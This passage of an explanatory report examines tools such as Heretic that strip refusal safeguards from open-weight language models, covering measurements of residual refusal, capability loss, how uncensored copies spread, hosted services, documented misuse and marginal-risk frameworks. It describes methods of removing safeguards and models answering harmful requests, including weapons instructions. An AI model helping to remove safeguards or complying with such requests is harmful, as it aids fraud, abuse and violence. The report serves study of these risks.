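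The supply of uncensored models does not depend on one person maintaining a tool. Weidmann ended the Heretic project in November 2026, and other developers continued it. NPR had reported in May that Weidmann was working to keep the tool available in case hubs took abliterated models down, but publishing the code had already made it hard to withdraw. Anyone with a copy can modify the program and use or share the new version. Young had modified it for the 2026 study, adding safeguard-removal methods that the original lacked.

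Supporting new model designs takes skilled work, and it is too early to tell whether Heretic's new maintainers will keep up. If they fall behind, the program will gradually become less useful for new releases, but existing copies will still work on the models they already support.

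## How complete the removal is and what it costs the model

Most uncensored models still refuse some requests, although the headline of NPR's report on them was that they "will never say 'no'". In Young's 2026 study, the original models refused about 80 per cent of harmful test requests on average, and the versions edited with Heretic refused about 32 per cent. Refusal rates for individual edited models ranged from under 1 per cent to 90 per cent.

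The quality of an uncensored model depends on how often it still refuses, how much of its ability it has kept, and whether its answers to harmful requests are useful. An edit that removes every refusal can also damage the model's reasoning, and a model that complies with a harmful request may still give a wrong answer. Heretic does not check whether the answers are useful.

### Counting the refusals that remain

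Residual refusal is the share of harmful test requests that a model still refuses after an edit. The figure depends on which requests the tester chooses and what counts as a refusal.

Heretic counts a response as a refusal if its opening contains any of 33 words or phrases. The list in Young's 2025 study included "sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". To check this method, Young ran 900 responses to harmful requests through a separate classifier. Phrase matching marked 28 per cent of the responses as refusals, while the classifier marked 4 per cent. Most of the responses on which the two methods disagreed contained a disclaimer but still helped with the request.

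Phrase counts can also miss refusals. Young cites an informal test on Heretic's project page in which a phrase search found 3 to 5 refusals per hundred requests and a judge model found more than 33. A judge model is a separate AI model that reads each response and labels it as a refusal or as compliance. It can recognise refusals in unfamiliar words, but it takes longer to run than a phrase search.

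In the 2026 study, Young expected that searching for refusal phrases would miss refusals that a judge model, WildGuard, would catch. Across 42 edited models, the two methods' average refusal rates differed by only half a percentage point, but the methods differed significantly on 25 of the models. If WildGuard was right, the phrase search counted too many refusals in some of these and too few in others. When Young searched whole responses instead of just the openings, the phrase-search rate rose to 8 points above WildGuard's, because long answers often include a warning near the end.

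Young also measured how well the two methods agreed on individual responses, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.73 for the original models but only 0.39 for the edited ones. Phrase counts therefore seem less reliable on edited models, which are the ones Heretic has to assess.

WildGuard makes mistakes too. In earlier research that Young cites, it scored 0.61 for agreement with human labels, compared with 0.37 for phrase matching and about 0.81 for judge models trained specifically for the task. Nobody, including Young, has checked WildGuard against human labels on edited models. A second judge model's labels closely matched WildGuard's, with an agreement score of 0.82, but two judges can make the same mistakes. Young recommends that future testers ask people to label about 100 disputed responses for each pair of models, plus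 a smaller sample on which the judges agree.

### Whether newer models are harder to strip

Weidmann reported in 2026 that the established kind of edit was often "woefully inadequate" on the latest models, and that a more recent kind worked much better. Young tested whether newer models are harder to strip of safeguards in general, which would be encouraging for developers. The test used five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family.

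Young gave every model the same search budget and rejected any edit that changed the model's other outputs beyond a fixed limit. Young then tested the best remaining version of each model on 972 harmful requests not used in the search, using WildGuard to count the refusals. The study compared feature-based edits, which follow Arditi and colleagues in suppressing the internal features behind refusal, with optimisation-based edits, the more recent kind that Weidmann favoured.

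The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more.

| Pair | Before editing | After feature-based edits | After optimisation-based edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| 2 | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| 3 | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| 4 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| 5 | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Safeguards were not consistently harder to remove from newer models. Pair 3 fits Weidmann's account best. Its two original models refused about equally often, but after feature-based edits the newer one refused 37 points more. Optimisation-based edits eliminated that gap. But in pair 1, the optimisation-based edit was less effective on the newer model than on the older one, although it was supposed to work well on recent models.

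In Pair 4, the newer original model's refusal rate was 18 points higher than the older one's, but the edited versions refused about equally often. The edits therefore removed more refusals from the newer model, which a comparison of the edited versions alone would not show.

Results also depended on the test requests. Young took 772 requests from public test sets and compiled the other 200, all about malicious code, from existing collections. In pair 2, after feature-based edits, the newer model's refusal rate was 49 percentage points higher than the older model's on the malicious-code requests but 7 points lower on the others. Testers using different sets would therefore have disagreed about which model refused more.

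Chance is a bigger problem. An automated search starts with random trials, so two runs on the same model can end with different edits. Young ran each search twice for pair 5, which had the smallest models. Residual refusal differed between the two runs in all ten combinations of model and method, typically by about 9 points and in one case by 25. The 14-point difference after optimisation-based edits fell to zero in the second run. Young ran each search only once for the other four pairs. If their results vary as much as those of pair 5, the 37-point gap in pair 3 is the only increase that clearly exceeds chance by both of Young's estimates of the variation.

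That gap may still be slightly overstated, because both models in pair 3 come from the organisation that developed WildGuard and were trained on some of the data used for WildGuard. The second judge model, from a different developer, gave a gap of 32 points.

Even a real difference between the newer and older models would be hard to explain, because they differ in size, internal design and training data as well as in safety training. Some developers are working on training that makes refusals survive this kind of edit, but Young's comparison cannot show whether any of these models benefited from it. The comparison does show that a single pair of models is a poor basis for concluding that newer models resist removal, or that they do not.

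### What KL divergence measures

Heretic's other score, for how much an edit has changed a model's responses to harmless requests, is a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence).

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. KL divergence is a number for how far one set of probabilities lies from another. If P is the original model's set and Q is the edited model's, then

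D(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to the same token, and Σ means adding up the results for all tokens.

Suppose that a response could begin with only three words. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the edited model gives them 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.15) ≈ 0.1079 − 0.0446 − 0.0405 ≈ 0.023

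The divergence is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as the probabilities become more different. If the edited model gave the three words probabilities of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.6, making the original model's most probable word very unlikely, the divergence would be about 1.56.

In the 2025 study, Young treated a divergence below 0.1 as excellent and one above 1.0 as a sign of significant change. The eight models edited with Heretic had divergences from 0.043 to 1.646 and, according to the phrase count, refused between 2 and 54 of 100 harmful requests. The two models that changed most, with divergences above 1.6, also refused the most requests, at 42 and 54.

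Heretic calculates the divergence only for the first token of each response to 100 harmless prompts. This is quick enough to repeat for every trial in a search, but it can miss damage later in a response. An edit might leave the opening of a calculation unchanged and cause a mistake five lines later. A high divergence can also be harmless. If the edited model begins its answers with "Sure" instead of "Certainly", the divergence may be large even though the answers are just as good.

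### What the edits cost in ability

Giving the original and edited versions of a model the same tests shows directly whether the edit has damaged it. Young did this in the 2025 study, which compared Heretic with three older tools on sixteen models. The tests covered exam questions in 57 subjects, primary-school arithmetic problems, and choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The table gives the average change in percentage points for three models whose original versions Young also tested.

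| Tool | Models handled (of 16) | Exam questions | School arithmetic | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heretic | 16 | −0.78 | −7.81 | −0.56 |
| Older tool A | 11 | −0.61 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| Older tool B | 9 | −0.12 | −0.28 | −0.08 |
| Older tool C | 5 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Some gaps in the older tools' coverage are combinations of tool and model that Young did not try. Heretic's coverage of all sixteen models means only that it ran to completion on each, and Young measured residual refusal for eight of them.

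Most of the score changes are too small to matter. The exception is Heretic's average loss of almost 8 points in arithmetic, which comes mostly from one model whose score fell from 70.9 to 52.1 per cent. The other two models lost 4.5 points and 0.15 points. Arithmetic is probably more fragile than the other skills because each step of a calculation depends on the one before, so a small early error can make the final answer wrong.

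These results do not show that the older tools were better. Young reported refusal counts only for Heretic, and an edit that barely changes a model will preserve both its abilities and its refusals. A fair comparison would match the tools on how much refusal they removed and then measure the damage. Young also tested only three models and ran each tool once per model.

In the 2026 study, the edited models lost little of their ability. Young gave 42 of them five tests on difficult exam questions, school mathematics, following instructions and two kinds of programming task. The average change per model ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Almost none of the models produced garbled or repetitive text, and all but one refused significantly fewer harmless requests than before.

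Some individual losses were much larger. One of the 42 models lost 13 points on a programming test. Young also tried a corrected version of one edit on four models, because a design feature had let part of the refusal signal through. All four then refused less. For one, the correction cut refusals by a further 20 points, but the model's average test score ended up 21 points below the original's, and its score on one programming test fell by 53 points.

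KL divergence did not predict this. The two largest average losses in the study, of 21 and 8 points, both came from edits within Young's limit on first-token divergence. Across 56 edited models, first-token divergence was almost uncorrelated with change in test scores (−0.03). It was also a poor guide in the 2025 figures. The model that lost 18.8 points in arithmetic had a divergence of 0.248, while another with a higher divergence, 0.317, lost almost nothing. The model with the lowest divergence, 0.043, lost 4.5 points.

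A measure that covers complete answers works better. Young took the original models' answers to 350 harmless prompts and calculated how much less likely each edited model was to write the same text. This had a correlation of −0.48 with the change in test scores, so models that differed more from their originals tended to lose more ability. The correlation is only moderate, so finding out whether a model can program still requires programming tests.

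Standard tests also miss some kinds of damage. Young's 2025 tests did not cover long conversations or specialist knowledge, and the 2026 study examined one response per prompt with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off. An edited model could pass all these tests and still lose track of what it is doing during a long task.

Some evidence also suggests that removing refusals leaves a model's understanding of right and wrong in place. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes an edit that removed refusals cleanly in two model families but only halved them in a third. In all three, a simple classifier could still identify moral content perfectly from the models' internal activity. This suggests that the knowledge behind a refusal is largely separate from the act of refusing, which fits with the small losses on most tests.

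### Why compliance is not competence

A test of residual refusal measures how often a model agrees to help, not how well it helps. In Young's 2026 study, a second classifier judged only 75 per cent of the edited models' non-refusals in the four larger pairs to be harmful. About two-thirds of the 42 models' non-refusals also hit a length limit, so the judges never saw how those answers ended. A classifier can also judge an answer harmful when it contains no working instructions.

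In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) measured willingness and skill separately. They tested three small models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) on 30 legitimate tasks in defensive computer security, such as repairing faulty code, and on 10 requests for help with misuse. Their edit suppressed refusal while the models were running, without permanently changing the weights. Unsafe compliance with the misuse requests rose from 10 to 47 per cent, but the average score on the security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1.

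The refusal edit raised the score hardly more than a random edit did, and the random edit raised it to 0.47 without increasing unsafe compliance. In an earlier round with fewer tasks, the refusal edit lowered the security scores of all three models. The models mainly lacked skill, which removing refusals could not give them. Training on 240 examples of security work raised the average score to 0.87.

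David and Gervais scored skill only on the legitimate tasks and did not grade the quality of the harmful answers. The original models had refused just 17 per cent of the legitimate tasks, so removing refusals could do little to raise those scores. The study also tested only ten misuse requests, and models this small are poor at difficult security work whether they refuse or not.

Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, tested willingness and skill on the same task. To produce training material for software that detects a well-known kind of database flaw, they asked models to add that flaw to safe programs. The models came from one family and had 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each worked on 20 longer programs and 50 short ones, three times over. Automatic checkers looked for the flaw, and two of the researchers inspected every program that a checker flagged. The table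 gives the results for the longer programs.

| Parameters | Refused before edit (%) | Refused after edit (%) | Succeeded before edit (%) | Succeeded after edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0 | 2 | 32 | 25 |
| 7 billion | 73 | 0 | 22 | 90 |
| 14 billion | 100 | 0 | 0 | 88 |

The smallest model already complied with requests before the edit, so the edit had nothing useful to remove. The model failed because it could not do the task. Sometimes it copied the safe program and added a comment, and sometimes it changed the wrong part. It succeeded on 50 per cent of the short programs before the edit and 48 per cent after.

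For the larger models, refusal was the main obstacle. The original 14-billion-parameter model refused every request, while the edited version succeeded on 88 per cent of the longer programs and 97 per cent of the short ones. The 7-billion-parameter model had already succeeded on about 81 per cent of the longer programs it did not refuse. The edit raised its overall success rate to 90 per cent, mostly because it now attempted the requests it had previously refused. Carleo and colleagues conclude that removing refusals lets a model use abilities it already has but does not give it new ones.

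Their task was fairly easy, however. The prompt named the flaw and explained how to introduce it, and a 7-billion-parameter model did about as well as one twice its size. The results show that stripped models can be both willing to do simple tasks like this one and capable of doing them, but not that they could plan an attack or find an unknown weakness in real software.

Carleo and colleagues' edits also had KL divergences of between 1.39 and 1.57, which counts as significant change on Young's scale, but at least 93 per cent of the programs that the edited models wrote had valid syntax. This is another sign that a high divergence doesn't necessarily mean the model is broken, although the researchers may have calculated divergence differently from Young.

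Getting round refusals with prompts can also reduce a model's accuracy. According to Young, *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reports drops of up to 92 per cent for some jailbreaks. Permanent edits need not have the same effect.

### Which claims about quality hold up

The evidence suggests that people can weaken the safeguards of almost any current open-weight model. *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (University of Waterloo, 2026) reports that researchers at the university and at FAR.AI, a non-profit AI security group, tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and defeated the built-in safeguards of all of them. This doesn't show that they removed every refusal, which is harder to do.

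The best uncensored models almost never refuse, but many others still do. Young tested eight edited models that other people had published, and WildGuard classified an average of 6 per cent of their responses as refusals. Four of them refused less often than any version of the same model from Young's own searches. One refused 1.4 per cent of requests, compared with 14 per cent for Young's best version, and another refused 0.7 per cent, compared with 10.8 per cent. These four models' average test scores also stayed within about a point of the originals'. Young's own refusal rates therefore reflect one limited search, and a more persistent person can do better.

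Figures from the maker of an edited model deserve less trust. The edited copy on Hugging Face came with a report of no refusals in 100 requests. Young tested a public model made from the same original with the same default settings, possibly the same copy, and it refused 26 per cent of the 972 requests. The most likely reasons for such a difference are that tools measure success on the same requests they use to choose their edits, and that they detect refusals by looking for certain phrases. A low KL divergence on the first token is equally weak evidence that a model has kept its abilities.

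Most of the safeguard-removing edits that researchers have tested left the model's abilities intact, at least on standard benchmarks. A few did serious damage, which the tool's own scores may not reveal. Weidmann's claim that the latest models need a newer kind of edit has good support in one of Young's five pairs and weak support in another.

The least certain point is whether an edited model gives useful help with serious harm. Neither of Young's studies had experts check whether dangerous instructions would work, and a model's skill at introducing a simple software flaw is weak evidence of its skill in chemistry or biology. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a model's capability as the outer limit of the uplift it could provide, where uplift is the help a person gets beyond what they could have managed without the model. An edit does not raise that limit, but a good one can make nearly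 all of the original model's ability available to someone the original would have refused.

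## How uncensored models spread and who uses them

Most people who use an uncensored model did not make it. Once someone has edited a model and uploaded it to a model hub, other people can download it without using a removal tool. The number of people able to run Heretic is therefore a poor guide to the number who can use the models it produces. In Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but distinguished this from offering stripped models to everyone.

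### From one edit to many copies

A newly edited model is often too large for a home computer, so other users compress it by storing each parameter less precisely. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but only about 4 at half a byte, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Free software makes the smaller copy, and a free chat program runs it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads written partly by the company's staff, describes a growing group of intermediaries who compress, adapt and repackage other people's models of all kinds.

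In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of the uncensored models behind criminal services, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face as of July 2025. About three-quarters (8,647) were compressed copies. Another 1,620 came from training or fine-tuning, 744 from merging several models into one, and 548 from abliteration. Compression seems to have little effect on how often these models refuse. In a small sample, the compressed copies answered 68 per cent of harmful prompts, and the versions they came from answered 72 per cent.

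A few uploaders account for most downloads of uncensored models. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 1,303 Hugging Face accounts offering these models and 43.1 million downloads. Five accounts provided 61 per cent of the downloads and twenty provided 86 per cent. The busiest account, apparently run by one person, hosted 1,593 models. Sokhansanj suggests that users tend to choose uploaders with an established reputation.

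For people who only want to use an uncensored model, the quality of the best published edit matters more than the average quality of edits made with a tool. A typical Heretic user may produce a mediocre edit, but downloaders can choose one that other users recommend. Some of the public models that Young tested refused less often than Young's own.

Copies also spread beyond Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of their models, a third of the total, on five other hubs, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope. Smaller hubs often mirror models from Hugging Face to attract users, so a model can spread without its uploader doing anything. Users sometimes move models themselves. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 image-generation models to Hugging Face after another hub, Civitai, had banned them. Language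 models are just as easy to re-upload.

### What the counts include

Published totals of uncensored models range from about 6,000 to more than 11,000. The largest totals are the oldest because the people who counted the models used different definitions, not because uncensored models are disappearing.

| Total | Data from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 11,598 (Lin and colleagues) | July 2025 | Models that a classifier judged to be uncensored, whatever their label |
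| 8,608 (Sokhansanj) | September 2025 | Models that matched any of 18 search terms |
| Over 6,000 (NPR) | May 2026 | Abliterated models |
| More than 6,500 (Stokel-Walker) | July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic |

Sokhansanj searched the names, tags and descriptions of models for words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay". Including "roleplay" would bring in models built for fiction, even if nobody had removed their refusals. The search found 8,608 models, about 0.4 per cent of the more than 2 million on the site. Their combined downloads only slightly exceeded the 38.4 million for one popular ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

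Lin and colleagues looked for uncensored models that were not described as uncensored. They started with 1,218 known uncensored models and as many ordinary ones, then mapped which models and training data each of 17,104 candidates derived from. A model trained on a collection of harmful answers is probably uncensored even if its description doesn't mention it, and they trained a program to make such inferences. It classified 99 per cent of the labelled models correctly, compared with 74 per cent for a keyword search.

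The study found that people had downloaded 25 uncensored models over a million times each, but this is weak evidence of demand for models with their safeguards removed. The study counted any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, including models that never had any. The most downloaded model on its list, with about 20 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which its developer had released without a moderation mechanism. Several others near the top were early models from before refusal training became common.

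The two counts from 2026 came from journalists, and neither explained their method. NPR's count covers abliterated models, which rose from about 600 in 2024, while Stokel-Walker's covers three tags, so the difference between 6,000 and 6,500 does not measure two months of growth. NPR also cited research by NCITE, a counter-terrorism consortium, which found that abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber those altered in other ways. In Lin and colleagues' data from July 2025, fine-tuned models outnumbered abliterated ones by three to one. If both findings are right, abliteration overtook fine-tuning in less than a year, as one would expect after a tool automated it. But Lin and colleagues put most compressed models in a separate category, while NCITE may have counted compressed copies of abliterated models as abliterated, so the two findings may not be comparable.

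Compressed copies probably inflate all four totals. If they made up three-quarters of the 6,500 tagged models, only about 1,650 separate edits would remain, and several of those might be edits of the same original. On the other hand, some people upload models without the tags, and nobody can count the models that people keep on their own computers or pass to friends.

Heretic's developer has claimed that the program made two thirds of uncensored models. No independent count confirms this. 10a Labs found that Heretic accounted for more than half of new uncensored models in November 2025, which makes the claim plausible for recent uploads, but that figure covers only one month's uploads, not all the uncensored models on a hub. The share would also depend on whether compressed copies of a Heretic model are counted as additional Heretic models.

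### Why downloads are not users

Download figures are even harder to interpret. Longpre and colleagues found that software often downloads old models automatically, without any meaningful use. One widely used program downloaded the same small model whenever its developers ran their tests. In their own statistics, the researchers therefore counted at most one download per user per day and, for some purposes, ignored models more than a year old. Outside researchers have to use public download counts, which are less precise.

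One person can also generate many downloads. Sokhansanj gives the example of someone who rents a new cloud computer for each session and has to download the model every time. Other use is missing from the figures. Hugging Face provided no download count for 837 of the models Sokhansanj studied, and a company can download a model once and then serve it to thousands of customers.

In Sokhansanj's data, compressed versions made up 47.5 per cent of the models but only 10.1 per cent of the downloads, which does not fit well with the idea that most downloads go to home users. Sokhansanj's explanation is that people prefer full-quality versions because those are better for further editing, and that many 8-billion-parameter models fit on a good gaming card without compression. Automatic downloads could be another reason. These percentages are rough, because Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels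 and treated unlabelled models as uncompressed.

### How the shared models respond

To check that the models were labelled correctly, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the modified models and to five ordinary ones. GPT-5 classified the answers as compliant or non-compliant, and its classifications matched Sokhansanj's on 299 of the 300 answers that Sokhansanj had classified by hand. The modified models complied with an average of 80.0 per cent of the prompts and the ordinary models with 19.2 per cent. Larger models were no more compliant than smaller ones.

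These averages do not measure the effect of modifying a model, because most of the 20 modified models did not come from the five ordinary ones. The lower average also depends heavily on one ordinary model that complied with 39 per cent of the prompts, while the other four average about 14 per cent. Complying with a prompt was not always dangerous. Many of the prompts tested European or Chinese regulations, and one asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Compliance rose from almost zero to over 75 per cent in a category that included more serious prompts, such as a request for a phishing script aimed at elderly people.

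Lin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing modified models alongside their originals. In a sample of 12 abliterated models, the share of 55 harmful prompts answered without a refusal phrase rose from 12.5 per cent before the edit to 68 per cent after it. GPT-4o's average rating of the answers' harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.5 to 4.3, though a high rating does not mean that an answer's instructions would work.

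Both studies collected their models before Heretic appeared. In the summer of 2025, anyone on Hugging Face could already choose from thousands of models that would answer most harmful requests.

### Hosted services

Anyone who downloads a model still needs a computer that can run it. This is a serious obstacle for the largest models, but *Guardrails Under Test* calls it "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". In that article, Adam Hadley worries that someone with enough hardware will run a frontier model with its safeguards removed in a permissive country and sell access to anyone with an account.

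In October 2025, services hosting uncensored models seemed rare. Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many inference providers, and found one uncensored model among 529. By September 2026, an American start-up was openly advertising hosted access to AI that "doesn't say no" (Gizmodo, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, 2026). According to SC Media (2026), customers can send requests to an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, through a web browser or from their own software. They need no graphics card or technical knowledge and can use the service from a phone.

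OpenRouter gave an incomplete picture even in 2025, because many services do not advertise which model they use. Lin and colleagues examined the settings pages, user discussions and network traffic of websites that promised uncensored text, and identified 52 that ran on uncensored open-weight models. Sexual role-play was offered by 37, general uncensored chat by 15, help with hacking or malicious code by 10, and adult storytelling by 8, and some sites offered more than one of these. About 70 per cent charged for access, through subscriptions or credits. Nearly half used at least one model whose licence did not allow commercial use, so licence terms had not deterred them much.

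The number of customers is uncertain. One of the role-play sites charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month and had more than 14,000 members on its discussion server, not all of whom were paying customers. Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts there that reported paying, which is a minimum because few people announce a subscription of this kind.

Hosting also removes some of an uncensored model's appeal to criminals. Customers of a hosted service, unlike people who run a model at home, have to trust an operator who can record every prompt and whom the police can identify.

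Some services advertised as uncensored AI rely on jailbreaking ordinary models, so such an advertisement does not prove that anyone removed a model's safeguards. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, 2026) describes a subscription chatbot marketed to cybercriminals as having no filters or guardrails. Researchers at the security company ThreatDown found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, a closed model. Trend Micro, another security company, had noticed in 2024 that sellers of criminal chatbots were training fewer models of their own and relying more on jailbreaks.

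### What people use them for

The broadest evidence about how people use uncensored models comes from uploaders' descriptions, which Lin and colleagues sorted by keyword. About 44 per cent of the models offered uncensored content in general, 30 per cent adult role-play, 20 per cent adult storytelling, 7 per cent coding without restrictions and under 4 per cent help with cyberattacks. Many models appeared in more than one group. An uploader's description is only a guess at what users will do, but software built on the models suggests similar uses. The researchers judged most of 229 such applications on GitHub to be benign, including voice assistants and tools for processing documents. They classed 14 as malicious, all for adult role-play or storytelling, including one that imitated Hitler.

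Lin and colleagues use the word "cybercrime" in their study's title, but they define it broadly. They count sexual role-play and storytelling as malicious services, although sexual fiction about adults is legal in many countries. Only 10 of the 43 websites they called malicious offered hacking or malicious code, so treating all 43 as evidence of crime would greatly overstate how much crime the study found.

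Some of the role-play involves serious abuse. The site with 14,000 members carried prompts that described child sexual abuse, and some users got around its rules against such prompts. Lin and colleagues traced the site's two basic chat options to uncensored open-weight models that the site had renamed. This is one of the best-documented harmful cases because the evidence covers both the material and the models behind the service. However, the site also gave its higher-paying members access to closed models, and the researchers did not establish which model answered which prompts.

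Evidence from criminal forums is more limited. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three forums and found 32 that referred to uncensored models. Twenty of these promoted applications. In the others, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for a commercial criminal chatbot, and one shared a script for doing so. The listings are good evidence that some criminals are interested in uncensored models and teach each other to use them, but they can't reliably show how many do, because the researchers searched for the names of known models and would have missed sellers who concealed which model they used. None of the listings shows that a model helped anyone commit a crime.

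NPR reported that a forum user recommended Heretic for scam calls, but nobody knows whether the person who asked for advice took it. Several people said on X that they had used abliterated models to make pornography. They had little reason to lie, but their posts cannot show how common this is.

Legitimate security work is better documented than most of the criminal use, partly because the people who do it publish their results, as Carleo's and Hadetskyi's teams did. The start-up selling hosted access says its purpose is security testing, and one of its founders told reporters that defenders need to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible". The company has a commercial reason to present its customers this way. Some of the hacking sites in Lin and colleagues' study displayed sample questions about carrying out attacks. A professional tester and a criminal might both ask such questions,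 so the wording of a request will often not reveal which of them is asking.

There is even less evidence about terrorist use. The member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI did not, as far as NPR reported, identify the model. The person may have used an abliterated model, jailbroken an ordinary one, or made up the claim. In April 2026 NCITE (2026) showed members of Congress how people could exploit "jailbroken" AI, and NPR reported that the demonstration included abliterated models. A demonstration can show what a model will answer, but it isn't evidence that extremists use it. One of the representatives afterwards described such software as available on "kind of the black market", though NPR pointed out that Hugging Face and GitHub are not black markets.

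Records of actual attacks usually cover all kinds of AI. Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. *Guardrails Under Test* doesn't say how many involved an uncensored model. Some may not have, since people have also used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence. To attribute any of these cases to an uncensored model, investigators would have to establish which model the attacker used and whether someone had removed its refusals.

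## How much risk the tools add

Even if investigators established that an attacker had used an uncensored model, they would still need to know what the attacker could have done without it. Someone who would have found the same instructions with a search engine gained little from the removal of the model's safeguards. Marginal risk is the risk that a release or tool adds to what already exists, and much of the disagreement about removal tools is about what to count as already existing.

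### The framework and its first official use

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. One of their examples was digitally altered sexual images of real people, made without consent:

1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out. Here it is mostly individuals and online groups, who target people they know as well as public figures.
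2. Establish the risk without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques.
3. Establish the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove known images, and a non-profit organisation coordinates the takedowns.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Users had trained them to depict specific people, and non-experts found the results much easier to use than Photoshop. Several real cases had already caused harm.
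5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Image models can run on a phone, so stopping their spread is not feasible, but cracking down on models tailored to this purpose is.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have robust safeguards, for example, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk of this kind. But they judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for that, defenders could use the models too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open ones. Open models have since become far better at this work. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026 one of them could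 build complete cyberattacks by itself.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six were not able to show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong. Most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing alternatives, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the six steps do not cover risks nobody has thought of, and that they cannot settle whether to release a model because they do not weigh risks against benefits.

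The US government used the same approach in July 2024, when the Department of Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) advised monitoring open-weight models without restricting them. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with public weights than with private ones, greater than the risk from less powerful AI models and other technology such as search engines, and added by future releases to the risk from models already public. It included the last condition because nobody can withdraw weights once they are public.

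NTIA's condition about future releases does not suit removal tools. These tools work on models that are already public, so they can raise the risk from a release long after anyone assessed it. The Financial Times, for instance, used Heretic on a model that Meta had published before the tool existed. An official who followed NTIA's conditions strictly would not count this kind of increase in risk.

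NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another one, and it called quantifying marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult", as Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) reported. It also pointed out that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after the model's release.

### The model, the tool and the copy

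A model, a removal tool and a finished uncensored copy can each add risk, but the baseline for measuring that risk differs. For the model, the baseline is the developer keeping the weights private. For the tool, it is removing refusals from the same public weights by an older method. For the copy, the weights and the tool already exist, so the added risk depends on how many people can download an uncensored model but could not have made one.

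Adding together the risks from a model's release, the tool that removes its safeguards and the upload of the modified version can count the same harm more than once. If a fraudster downloads a model whose safeguards someone removed with Heretic, the fraud may have depended on all three, and attributing it in full to each would count it three times.

A removal tool also adds little risk when a developer releases a model with weak refusals, because there is little to remove. In that case, the tool's marginal risk is low only because the model is already dangerous without it.

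### Compared with a web search

People who doubt that AI models add much risk often point out that the information the models provide is already on the internet. In 2024 this view had good support. NTIA's *Public Safety* stated that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help than the internet with tasks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack.

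Tech Against Terrorism's pilot benchmark, which Adam Hadley published in July 2026, suggests that this is no longer true. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models (23 open-weight and four closed). The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse in its catalogue. Each prompt came in three versions, one with an openly harmful purpose, one with no stated purpose and one from a supposed researcher.

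For the comparison with a web search, a software agent ran equivalent searches and gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time. Graders judged that around a third of the models' responses gave real help beyond the search results. Fifteen models produced at least one response about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

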